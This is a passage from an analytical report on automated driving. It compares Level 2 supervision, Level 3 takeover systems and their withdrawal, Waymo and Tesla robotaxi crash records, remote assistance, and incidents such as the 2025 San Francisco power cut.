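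People who favour monitoring can accept all of this. Fridman expected cameras to help in the short and long term if carmakers integrated them well. Koopman thinks monitoring has to become "attention management", in which the car helps the driver stay alert. If the driver doesn't respond, the car should drive more cautiously and eventually stop somewhere safe. He adds that when a crash is blamed on inattention, people should ask whether the monitoring detected it and whether the car did anything about it.

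Both sides are right about different drivers. Looking at a phone is good evidence that a driver isn't ready to act, so cameras can reduce the failures caused by obvious distraction. But a driver can watch the road without being ready to act, and cameras can do much less for one who sees a stopped car and waits because she expects her own car to brake. What the carmaker has led her to expect probably matters more than where she is looking.

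### What carries over to Level 3

A Level 3 car has to brake for a stopped vehicle by itself, so the frontal crashes are useful mainly as a guide to what happens if it fails to brake. Some Level 2 drivers, whose only job was to watch, missed hazards that were visible for more than ten seconds. A Level 3 user who is allowed to read is unlikely to watch more reliably, so carmakers shouldn't count on users to catch what the sensors miss.

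A driver who misses a hazard while supervising the car may still respond to a takeover request. In most of the frontal Autopilot crashes, a loud alarm five seconds before impact might have prevented the collision, but a car can't warn of a danger it doesn't detect. The clarity of the warning also matters. Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, describes an early Ford trial with General Motors' Super Cruise in which 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged. A quarter assumed that the car could steer itself if the lane markings disappeared. Ford says it improved its own displays and messages before the launch. Even so, the trial is another reason to suspect that takeover experiments overestimate how reliably customers respond.

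Accidental overrides carry over more directly from Level 2. A Level 3 user can knock the wheel while reaching for a bag, just as a Level 2 driver can. But the Level 3 user is less likely to notice that the automation has switched off, because she was not watching the road.

### Test cars with trained safety drivers

Companies that develop driverless taxis usually begin with a trained employee behind the wheel, who watches the road and steps in when something goes wrong. Unlike a carmaker's customer, the employee does this as a job. Fridman described these supervised taxis as "really level two systems" with a different design philosophy.

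Test fleets can also be used to estimate what would have happened without a human takeover, which crash records don't show. Engineers simulate the recorded scene with the software still driving and see whether it would have hit anything. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) uses this method and covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a trained operator on board. The cars had 18 real contacts with other road users or objects, many of them minor. The simulations predicted another 29 if the operators had not taken over.

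On these figures, the operators prevented 29 of 47 contacts, or 62%. Allowing for chance, the true share is probably between about half and three quarters, which overlaps with the result from the test track. Even if the operators had caused all 18 real contacts by intervening wrongly, supervision would still have reduced the total, because the cars would have had 29 contacts without it. This is the best road evidence that supervision can make an automated car safer.

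This evidence depends on Waymo's simulations of its own cars, including its assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted. Nearly all the contacts also involved a mistake by another road user, so many were not software failures in the usual sense. Waymo expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, so they don't show how well operators prevent the worst crashes. The software also dates from 2019, and the same operators would need to intervene less often in a better car.

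Training and pay don't guarantee attention either. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone.

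## Level 3 cars in customers' hands

Uber paid its safety driver to watch the road, but carmakers let people who bought a Level 3 car look at a phone, as long as they stayed ready to take over. Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW all began with systems for traffic jams, where speeds are low and a mistake does less harm.

### Three systems for traffic jams

The table follows the comparison by Hua and colleagues, with later speed changes added.

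| | Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and launch | Legend; Japan, 2021 | S-Class and EQS; Germany, 2022, then California and Nevada | 7 Series; Germany, 2024 |
| Roads | Divided highways | Divided highways that the carmaker has mapped | Divided highways that the carmaker has mapped |
| Top speed | About 50 km/h | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h in Germany; 40 mph in the US | 60 km/h |
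| What the camera checks | Direction of the face, open eyes, movement | Head and both eyes | Alertness, seating position, seat belt |
| Time to respond | Not published, perhaps 5 to 10 seconds | 10 seconds | Probably 10 seconds |
| If nobody responds | Moves to the outermost lane or the hard shoulder, if there is one, and stops | Stops in its lane with hazard lights on and calls the emergency services | Stops in its lane with hazard lights on |

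During the ten seconds, a Mercedes-Benz shows a message on two screens, turns on red lights in the steering wheel, sounds a chime and tightens the seat belt. BMW monitors the driver with a camera and with sensors in the steering wheel and pedals. Such cameras and sensors can establish that the driver is awake and in her seat, which is most of what receptivity means, but not whether she knows what is happening on the road.

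From spring 2025, Drive Pilot worked at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane of German motorways, according to F-NEWS's *Autopilot auf dem Rückzug*, which summarises reporting by the magazine Auto Bild. Market analysts at S&P Global (2025) noted that Mercedes-Benz achieved this with a software update, without changing the hardware.

The higher speed limit made the system more useful but its emergency stop more dangerous. In ten seconds a car covers about 170 metres at 60 km/h and 260 metres at 95 km/h, and a collision at the higher speed involves two and a half times as much energy. A car that stops in its lane in a traffic jam mostly annoys drivers who are already moving slowly, but at 95 km/h the drivers behind have to react quickly. The risk of stopping, *s*, therefore rises with the speed limit unless the car can get out of the way. Honda's system is the oldest and slowest of the three,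 and the only one that tries to reach the hard shoulder.

### How much a clean record proves

Hua and colleagues found no crash involving a Level 3 system in US federal data up to 13 June 2025. They also wrote that little was known about how safe these systems are in real traffic. Since BMW sold its system only in Germany, the American record covers only Drive Pilot in two states.

The value of a crash-free record depends on how far the cars drove. If crashes happen at random, at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in *N* miles is e^(−λ*N*). That chance falls to 5% when λ*N* is about 3, so if the true rate were higher than 3/*N*, a crash-free record would have less than about a 5% chance. The upper 95% confidence limit on the crash rate is therefore about 3/*N*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

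The distance was probably short. In June 2025, Mercedes-Benz USA's *DRIVE PILOT Software Update* (2025) told dealers to update 114 cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years in one service campaign, though more may have been sold. Suppose each of these cars drove 1,000 miles a year with the system on, or about 50 hours in traffic averaging 20 mph.

| Crash rate to rule out | Crash-free miles needed | Time for 114 cars |
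|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 2.6 years |
| 1 in 1 million miles | 3 million | 26 years |
| 1 in 100 million miles | 300 million | 2,600 years |

If the second row stands for crashes with injuries and the third for deaths, the American fleet was far too small to show that Drive Pilot was safe in either respect. With ten times as many cars, it would still have needed more than two and a half years to rule out a rate of one injury crash per million miles. A single crash wouldn't have proved much either, because one crash in *N* miles raises the upper limit on the crash rate only from 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N*.

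To be fair, a comparison should set Level 3 cars against similar cars that people drive themselves in the same traffic jams. Drivers in jams collide often but rarely kill anyone, so a Level 3 system for jams should have fewer serious crashes per mile than the average driver even if it drives no better. Researchers would also have to know whether the system was on, and Hua and colleagues warn that this is often unclear after a crash.

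Carmakers could learn more about takeovers from a small fleet. The rule of three applies to takeovers as well as miles. To show that *a*, the crash risk after a takeover, is below 10 in 10,000, a carmaker needs 3,000 takeovers without a crash. If each of the 114 cars issued 100 takeover requests a year, that would take about three months. In the earlier example of a slow jam beside an empty hard shoulder, *a* had to be below 1.9 in 10,000 for handing over to be safer than stopping. Showing that would take about 16,000 crash-free takeovers, or nearly a year and a half.

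The same logs would give *r*, the share of requests that drivers answer. American crash reports contain neither figure, and they leave out the cars in Germany and Japan. A useful record from those countries would list miles driven with the system on, requests issued, requests ignored, and any crash in the first minute after a takeover.

### Sleeping, changing seats and ignoring requests

Most of what researchers know about misuse comes from studies, not from customers' cars. Hua and colleagues cite Shi and Frey (2021), who found a 3.38% rate of sleeping during Level 3 driving. In a 2024 study by Schwindt-Drews and colleagues, two participants changed their seating position while the system was driving. Wörle and Metz (2023) also count driving under the influence as misuse, and found that people can wrongly believe sleeping or leaving the seat is acceptable. Hua and colleagues list ignored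 takeover requests as another predictable misuse, but give no rate.

Sleeping at that rate would not by itself make handing over a bad idea. In the earlier example of a fast motorway without a hard shoulder, 95% of drivers responded, and handing over led to 13.5 crashes per 10,000 requests, compared with 50 if the car stopped at once. If another 3.38% were asleep and none of them woke up, the response rate would fall to about 92% and the crashes would rise to about 16. A driver who does wake up may be more worrying, because she counts as having responded but may drive badly.

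The rate could be higher among customers, because study participants know they are being observed, whereas a commuter may have been through the same jam two hundred times without incident. Hua and colleagues also expect people to watch the road less as these systems spread. But the rate could be lower, because a customer's car has a camera that looks for closed eyes. It is unclear how well the cameras in these three cars prevent sleep, and Hua and colleagues doubt that monitoring alone will be enough.

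One classification, adapted from a standard for medical devices, divides misuse into three types. A driver may get wrong or incomplete information from the car, knowingly stop paying attention, or use the system where it isn't meant to be used. A driver who mistakenly thinks she is allowed to sleep needs a clearer explanation. If she knows the rule and sleeps anyway, an explanation won't help, so the car has to detect that she is asleep and act.

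A driver could easily confuse the two automated modes in BMW's 7 Series, the first car approved with both a Level 2 and a Level 3 system. In a traffic jam, the Level 3 system lets her read. When traffic speeds up, she has to take over, and she can then switch on the Level 2 system, which also steers with her hands off the wheel. The car feels much the same in both modes, but in Level 2 she has to watch the road. Turquoise lights on the steering wheel indicate when she may look away. According to Hua and colleagues, few people have used these systems and nobody has evaluated the displays comprehensively. Road data are still needed to show whether customers reliably notice when the lights go out.

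Heinrich and colleagues (2025), also cited in that review, suggest that drivers can lose trust in Drive Pilot when its requests to monitor the road turn out to be unnecessary. Some will presumably stop using the system. Others may keep using it but take the next request less seriously, which would lower *r*.

### Why the carmakers withdrew

Mercedes-Benz presented its renewed S-Class in January 2026 without Drive Pilot and planned to leave the system out of the EQS as well. BMW dropped Personal Pilot L3 from the 7 Series that spring. Stellantis had already shelved its Level 3 system, AutoDrive, in 2025 before any customer could buy it. In November 2026, Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* still described both German carmakers as having left Level 3 for the time being.

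Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that it had reassessed the system's value to customers and the difficulty of certifying it state by state in the US. trend's *Mercedes bremst laut "Handelsblatt" beim autonomen Fahren* relays a report of high production costs and low demand. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too weak to make Level 3 profitable, according to S&P Global. Interia's *To mogło zmienić sposób korzystania z samochodów. BMW i Mercedes blokują projekt* reports that BMW also pointed to the cost of developing the system and meeting the regulations. For Stellantis, TimesLIVE lists high costs, technological challenges and doubts about demand. None of the three companies cited crashes or failed takeovers.

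Few people paid for Level 3, which was expensive and restricted. S&P Global puts the price in Germany at €6,000 to €7,000 for a system that worked only in good weather on approved motorways, and only up to 60 km/h until Mercedes-Benz raised its limit. It also switched itself off regularly. BMW's system also needed a recognisable vehicle ahead, according to F-NEWS. The Level 2 package that replaces it costs €1,450 on BMW's iX3 and works at up to 130 km/h, according to TechRider's *De ce renunță BMW și Mercedes la Nivelul 3 de conducere autonomă*. The driver has to watch the road but can use the package for most of a motorway trip.

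The economics look no better for carmakers. A McKinsey survey reported by TimesLIVE put the cost of developing a Level 3 motorway system at up to $1.5 billion, about double that of a Level 2 system that also handles city streets. Mercedes-Benz's American software update went to 114 cars, but a carmaker charging €6,000 (about $7,000) per car would need more than 200,000 buyers to recover $1.5 billion, even if the sensors cost nothing.

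So the withdrawals are evidence about the business, but weak evidence about whether takeovers are dangerous. Safety still matters to the business, because much of the expense comes from making it safe for the driver to look away. This requires backup steering, brakes and power, more sensors, and extensive testing. Carmakers chose narrow operating conditions partly because they could be liable for a crash. A cheaper Level 3 system with fewer restrictions might have sold better but been more dangerous.

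The withdrawals may also affect safety because of what customers use instead. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes-Benz's new Level 2 system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, lacks the full set of backups needed to keep driving after a failure. It also relies on the driver to notice errors, and the track experiments and Tesla's crashes showed that drivers who look attentive often fail to do so. An S-Class owner used to reading in traffic jams now has a system that works in more places but needs her to watch all the time. She is less safe than before if she keeps reading, but she may be safer if she watches, since supervision catches many errors. Nobody can tell from the sales decisions whether more owners will read or watch.

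Mercedes-Benz is still working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), which it expects to offer in a few years. That would remove the main commercial complaint, but at that speed a car travels about 360 metres during a ten-second wait, and stopping in the lane would be far more dangerous than in a jam.

### Ford, GM and the Chinese approvals

Ford plans to sell an "eyes-off" system in 2028, according to ecomento's *Fords neue Elektroauto-Plattform soll fortschrittliche Fahrassistenz einführen* (2026). From 2027, Ford plans to equip a new range of cheaper electric cars, including a pickup at around $30,000, with new hardware for hands-free driving that still requires the driver to watch the road. Ford is developing the system itself and claims that this costs 30% less than buying it from suppliers.

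Ford's system will work on certain highways and cost extra, according to S&P Global, though Ford has not set a price. *Ford Execs Stick to 2029 EV Breakeven Target* (De Lombaerde, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 Ford was still planning more investment in its Fathom electric pickup for the following year and expected revenues to climb in early 2028. This is stronger evidence that the pickup will arrive on schedule than that the software will.

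General Motors is also aiming for 2028, but it now rejects the Level 3 label. When it announced an eyes-off system for the Cadillac Escalade IQ in October 2025, Mobility Engineering Tech's *GM Announces SAE Level 3 Autonomy and SDV Technology* and others reported it as Level 3. A year later, GM's chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, called Level 3 "a kind of awkward, uncanny valley" at an event covered by Observer's *Mary Barra Pushes GM into A.I. and Autonomous Driving* (2026). He said GM was not developing it and would go straight to a car that can operate safely without continuous supervision.

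That description doesn't establish the car's level, because a Level 3 car doesn't need continuous supervision either. The level depends on whether the car always reaches a safe stop when nobody takes over, and Anderson seems to mean that it will. *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) reports his view that there is a gap between systems that need a ready human and those that don't, and that GM intends to skip it. The test cars have backup steering, brakes and power. Earlier reports said that a person would still have to drive on off-ramps, which is compatible with Level 4 as long as the car can park itself safely if that person doesn't respond. Outsiders can't tell which level GM has built until it explains what the car does if nobody takes over on a bridge without a shoulder.

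GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said that pre-production vehicles had covered more than five million miles on American roads in eight months. By the rule of three, five million crash-free miles would rule out a crash rate above 0.6 per million miles. But someone was presumably watching the road in these cars, so their miles aren't evidence about a car whose driver is watching a film. The system will work on highways at first. It will later be extended to pickups and smaller SUVs, but GM has given no date for that.

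China is moving in the opposite direction from Germany, and the government approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. UA.News' *Volkswagen receives China permit to test Level 3 system* reports that a Changan saloon is limited to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing, and an Arcfox saloon from the carmaker BAIC to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing. These conditions are as narrow as those that hurt sales in Germany, but the approvals are for pilots, which are not yet aimed at sales.

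Guo Shougang, an official at China's industry ministry, said a second round of pilots was under way in October 2026, according to Zaobao's *中国工信部司长：自动驾驶即将进入商业化推广阶段* (2026). He also promised closer monitoring of the cars on the road, which could produce the takeover records that the American crash data lack. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that China has published its first mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4. Volkswagen has a permit to test a Level 3 system in Hefei but not to sell it. It hopes to deliver its first Level 3 functions in the second half of 2027, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026).

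It is less clear what Chinese drivers may do in these cars. Luo and Dong (2025), in *China Launches L3 Automated Driving, But Legal and Safety Risks Persist*, write that the approved systems allow people to take their hands and eyes off the driving to a limited extent, but S&P Global states that China prohibits hands-free driving at both Level 2 and Level 3. Luo and Dong argue that drivers should stay vigilant anyway, because people need five to ten seconds to regain awareness and current systems give only a few seconds' warning. They also worry about sudden braking for shadows or bridges. If carmakers need users to stay vigilant, their Level 3 cars rely on human supervision, which the evidence so far suggests is unreliable.

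### Skipping Level 3

John Krafcik, former head of the driverless-taxi company Waymo, told Reuters, in a report carried by TimesLIVE, that carmakers and customers were finding that with Level 3 "the juice isn't worth the squeeze". His argument is about money, and he has a reason to prefer Level 4 because Waymo built it. Paul Thomas of the supplier Bosch, which has no such reason, was also unsure whether Level 3 would ever make financial sense.

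The safety argument against Level 3 usually starts with Google employees who stopped paying attention in the company's early test cars. But Google had told them to watch the road all the time, so they failed at supervision, which Level 3 does not require. F-NEWS gives another reason why Google decided not to build a Level 3 system, which is that test drives showed how long people needed before they were fully fit to drive again. That would count directly against Level 3, and it agrees with the simulator study in which steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle. But F-NEWS gives no figures and is a distant source for what Google found.

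Bryant Walker Smith prefers Level 4 because it is difficult to build a car that keeps driving safely while it waits for the driver to take over. Mercedes-Benz's plans support his view. According to WardsAuto, the company's new Level 2 system mainly needs complete backups for steering, braking and power to reach Level 3. GM is putting the same backups into a car that it does not want to call Level 3. A carmaker that installs these backups already has much of what Level 4 requires.

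A Level 3 car still can't always reach a safe place to stop. Adding that ability may be a modest step on a motorway with a continuous hard shoulder, where it would be odd to rely on a person instead, but it may be the hardest part of the project on a road with long bridges, tunnels or roadworks. Skipping Level 3 on such a road requires either a much better car or a system that doesn't operate on that stretch.

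### Keeping it

Doug Field, who leads Ford's electric vehicle programme, wants to give people something sooner. "We can start saving them time immediately," he told Reuters in the report TimesLIVE carried, "and do it in a very affordable way." Visconti recalls in *Ford promises a Level 3 autonomous future (eventually) by 2028* that Ford said in 2016 it would skip Level 3 and sell a Level 4 car by 2021, but in 2026 Ford's customers still have to watch the road.

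This history is the strongest point in Level 3's favour. While carmakers work on Level 4, most of their customers will be using Level 2. A Level 3 car has to brake for a stationary vehicle like those in the fatal San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, whether or not its driver is looking. During those years, a Level 3 car that sometimes hands over badly could well be safer than a Level 2 car that depends on its driver without alerting them, if both are on the same road at the same speed. That comparison fails if the extra comfort leads people to drive much more, or if carmakers raise the speed before they improve how the car stops.

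Supporters also argue that carmakers should learn within limited conditions and expand from there. *Building trust in eyes-off driving at GM* (Harber, 2026) describes a "domain-by-domain rollout", in which GM tests each capability in real conditions before moving on to the next. Mercedes-Benz did something similar when it raised its system's top speed from 60 to 95 km/h. Expanding gradually is sensible, but it doesn't justify having a person on standby, because a Level 4 car can also start on one motorway at low speed. The person is useful to the carmaker only in situations where the car can't yet stop safely on its own, which are also where a bad takeover does the most harm.

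Learning also requires many miles of driving, which expensive options in luxury cars don't provide. If Ford sold 100,000 pickups with the system and each drove 1,000 miles a year with it on, they would cover three million miles in 11 days. But at one injury crash per million miles, they would have about 100 injury crashes in the first year. If Ford released the system to 3,000 cars first, they would take a year to cover three million miles. At the same crash rate, we would expect about three injury crashes in that year, with only a 5% chance of none.

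## Road evidence from cars without a driver

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Level 3 cars have not covered a comparable distance. Because the taxis had no driver to catch the car's errors or to interfere, their crash record is the best available evidence on *q*, the car's own failure rate.

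### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The crash counts below are approximate because they are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers |
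|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |

Because there were only three serious crashes, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also needs the police report before it can classify a crash as serious, so the count may rise by a few. The injury figures are based on far more crashes and leave little doubt that the taxis do better than the benchmark.

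Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers depends on the city. Its injury rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is 65% below the benchmark in Los Angeles and 90% below it in San Francisco. The same car would show a smaller reduction on roads where people crash less often.

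The result is weakest for front-to-rear crashes. Waymo had 88 with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected, and 34 in which an airbag fired, 41% fewer than the 57 expected. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the benchmark. Software can do little about a driver who runs into the back of a stationary car. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes one such crash, in which a Waymo was hit while waiting at a red light in Atlanta in September 2026. Such crashes would also explain why Waymo's own airbags fired in only about 13 of the 80 airbag crashes. But a taxi that brakes or stops unexpectedly would produce the same pattern, and Waymo's summary does not distinguish between these two causes.

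### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where the taxis operate. They keep only passenger vehicles on the road types in the comparison, which excludes freeways. They then give more weight to the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile.

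The benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Since Waymo counts how often one of its own cars is in a crash, the second figure is the fair comparison. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

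NHTSA estimates that people also fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury to NHTSA. To compensate, Waymo raises the human benchmark for crashes with any injury from about 2.6 to 3.77 per million miles. Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower than the uncorrected benchmark. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

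The comparison with human drivers still has limits. None of the five cities gets much snow. Crashes are more common late at night, but the mileage data are annual averages, so the researchers can't adjust for the time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. The age of the cars seems to matter little. An insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than for recent models. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so there is no crash rate for them to compare with Waymo's.

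### Peer review and outside criticism

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed analysis of eleven types of crash over Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87 to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles or a single vehicle were also significantly rarer. Front-to-rear crashes were not among the significant reductions, which fits the weaker result in the later data. No type was significantly more common than in the benchmark, but some types had so few crashes that the analysis could have missed a moderate increase.

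The study comes from Waymo's own research programme and uses mileage the company supplied. Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that critics want more independent evaluations. Analysts also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, and that the worst crashes are too rare for firm conclusions. Outsiders can at least repeat the calculations, because Waymo publishes its mileage by area and identifies the crashes it reported to NHTSA.

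It is still unclear how much Waymo reduces deaths. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die on the roads. At that rate, one would expect three or four deaths in 271 million miles, which Waymo considers too few for a statistical comparison.

### From city streets to motorways

Level 3 systems work mainly on motorways, which Waymo's comparison excludes. The crash types show how much this matters.

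| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

The first three rows account for 63% of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided, but motorways have few pedestrians or cyclists and no ordinary intersections. Front-to-rear and sideways crashes are typical of motorway traffic, and Waymo had 100 of these instead of 237, a reduction of 58%. That is still large, but it was measured at city speeds, where a car needs much less distance to stop.

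Roadworks are a particular worry. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled cars in June 2026 because they could enter closed construction zones, and that California barred the company from the state's freeways in November after cars drove into closed sections. Albeu is an Albanian news site far from these events, so the report needs confirmation. If it is right, even a company with Waymo's record has trouble with roadworks, a standard reason for a Level 3 takeover request. A person on standby would help only if the car recognised the closure and requested a takeover.

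### Tesla's robotaxis, with and without a monitor

A low *q* for Waymo does not mean that other companies' cars are as good, and there is much less data on them. In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI claimed 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). Tesla later claimed no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with AI. That mileage is hard to reconcile with the nearly 2 million miles reported for the end of September, unless the fleet was growing extremely fast or the two figures count different miles.

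If Tesla's claim of no injuries in 3.11 million miles is accurate, the rule of three would put its injury rate below about 1 per million miles. The human benchmark for Waymo's routes in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so average drivers there would have had about ten over that distance. A fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about a one in eight chance of recording none. Tesla's claim suggests a low injury rate but doesn't establish whether its cars are safer or less safe than Waymo's. Tesla also keeps its taxis on slow streets within limited areas, so they face less danger per mile. In NHTSA's 43 crash reports on Tesla's robotaxis, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*.

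In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the blogger Motorhead (2026) argues that Tesla's robotaxi crashes are growing faster than its miles. Crash reports almost doubled after July, from 22 to 43, but the driverless miles Tesla claims rose about eightfold over roughly the same period. Neither this comparison nor Motorhead's gives a crash rate, because the crash reports include rides with a safety monitor on board and Tesla's mileage excludes those rides.

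The same gap makes it impossible to tell whether the monitors prevent crashes. Raw crash counts can be misleading, as they are for the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi. Four of its eight reported crashes happened in the taxi service, all at 5 mph or less and without injuries. The other four happened during testing with a driver at the wheel, including one at 53 mph on a highway and two with minor injuries. Tesla has withheld the descriptions of these four test crashes. The test drivers were using faster roads that the taxi service avoids, so the counts don't show that the drivers made the cars more dangerous. In one of the taxi crashes, the monitor on board failed to prevent the car from driving into a flooded pothole in a car park.

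### What a driverless car asks for

Driverless cars still get help from people. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its specialists can advise on situations such as an unusual road closure but cannot steer or brake. If nobody answers, the lorry pulls off the road by itself.

In its letter to Markey, Waymo describes requests to its agents that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. Agents do not watch the cars. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends an agent a question. It keeps driving or waits, then uses or rejects the answer. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the agent's time to look at the scene. In the vast majority of cases, the car has resolved the situation by itself before the answer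 arrives.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticizes all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often their cars request remote help. An earlier letter from the office cites a former Waymo operator who said in 2021 that he intervened about 30 times a day, although Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements for all of 2020. One anonymous account is weak evidence, and he may have been counting something other than disengagements.

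Staffing limits how much remote help Waymo's cars can get. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also reports that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. That makes about 11,800 hours of work a week for 400,000 trips, or less than two minutes per trip, even if the agents were always busy. This is too little time for them to be secretly driving the cars, but enough to answer several questions on every trip, so the low staffing does not prove that requests for help are rare.

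Critics also worry about transmission delays. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines, and Markey's office found averages of 100 to 300 milliseconds across the companies that answered. A car at 30 mph moves about three metres in 250 milliseconds. Such a delay could be dangerous if someone were steering the car remotely, but it hardly matters if they are deciding whether a road is closed.

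Tesla lets its remote staff drive as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* lists five collisions that followed such a takeover. In the fastest two, at 8 and 9 mph, the cars hit a metal fence and a construction barrier. In the slowest, a car edging past a parked SUV touched it at 0.4 mph. The damage was mostly slight, but nobody outside Tesla knows how many takeovers there were, so the crash rate is unknown. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto a hard shoulder at 2 mph, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

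Remote help sometimes resolves a situation. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a way round an obstacle, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path. Once the road was clear, it backed up, received a new suggestion and drove on. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a child, who had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car from the traffic lane to the kerb. The agent could not have prevented the collision, since Waymo leaves emergency braking and swerving entirely to the car.

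### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told the cars to pull over, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

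A queue like this can grow very quickly. In an illustrative case, 70 agents who each need 20 seconds per request can answer 210 requests a minute. If the cars send 300 a minute, the queue grows by 90 every minute. After ten minutes, 900 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait more than four minutes for an answer that normally takes seconds. The same mechanism explains how a small safety check could block streets when thousands of junctions changed in the same way at the same time.

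The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, which the cars need to reach their helpers, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Some robotaxis made the situation still worse by blocking others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that the cars may then have to move in a particular order, which is difficult to arrange if each one gets help separately.

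Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should demand proof that the company could cope with an earthquake. Waymo's main technical remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, with less need to ask a person.

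The power cut is an argument for having someone on board. A person in the car can help without a network connection and without waiting for a remote agent to become available. This advantage is greatest when many cars meet the same problem at once, because a shared pool of remote agents is then least able to cope.

### A wrong answer in Austin

In autumn 2025, schools in Austin and Atlanta reported that Waymo's cars were driving past school buses that had stopped for children, which is illegal. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and Waymo updated the software on 3,067 cars.

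The violations continued, and at least one involved a human agent. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes that violation, which occurred in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop signs. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them while the Waymo was still stopped.

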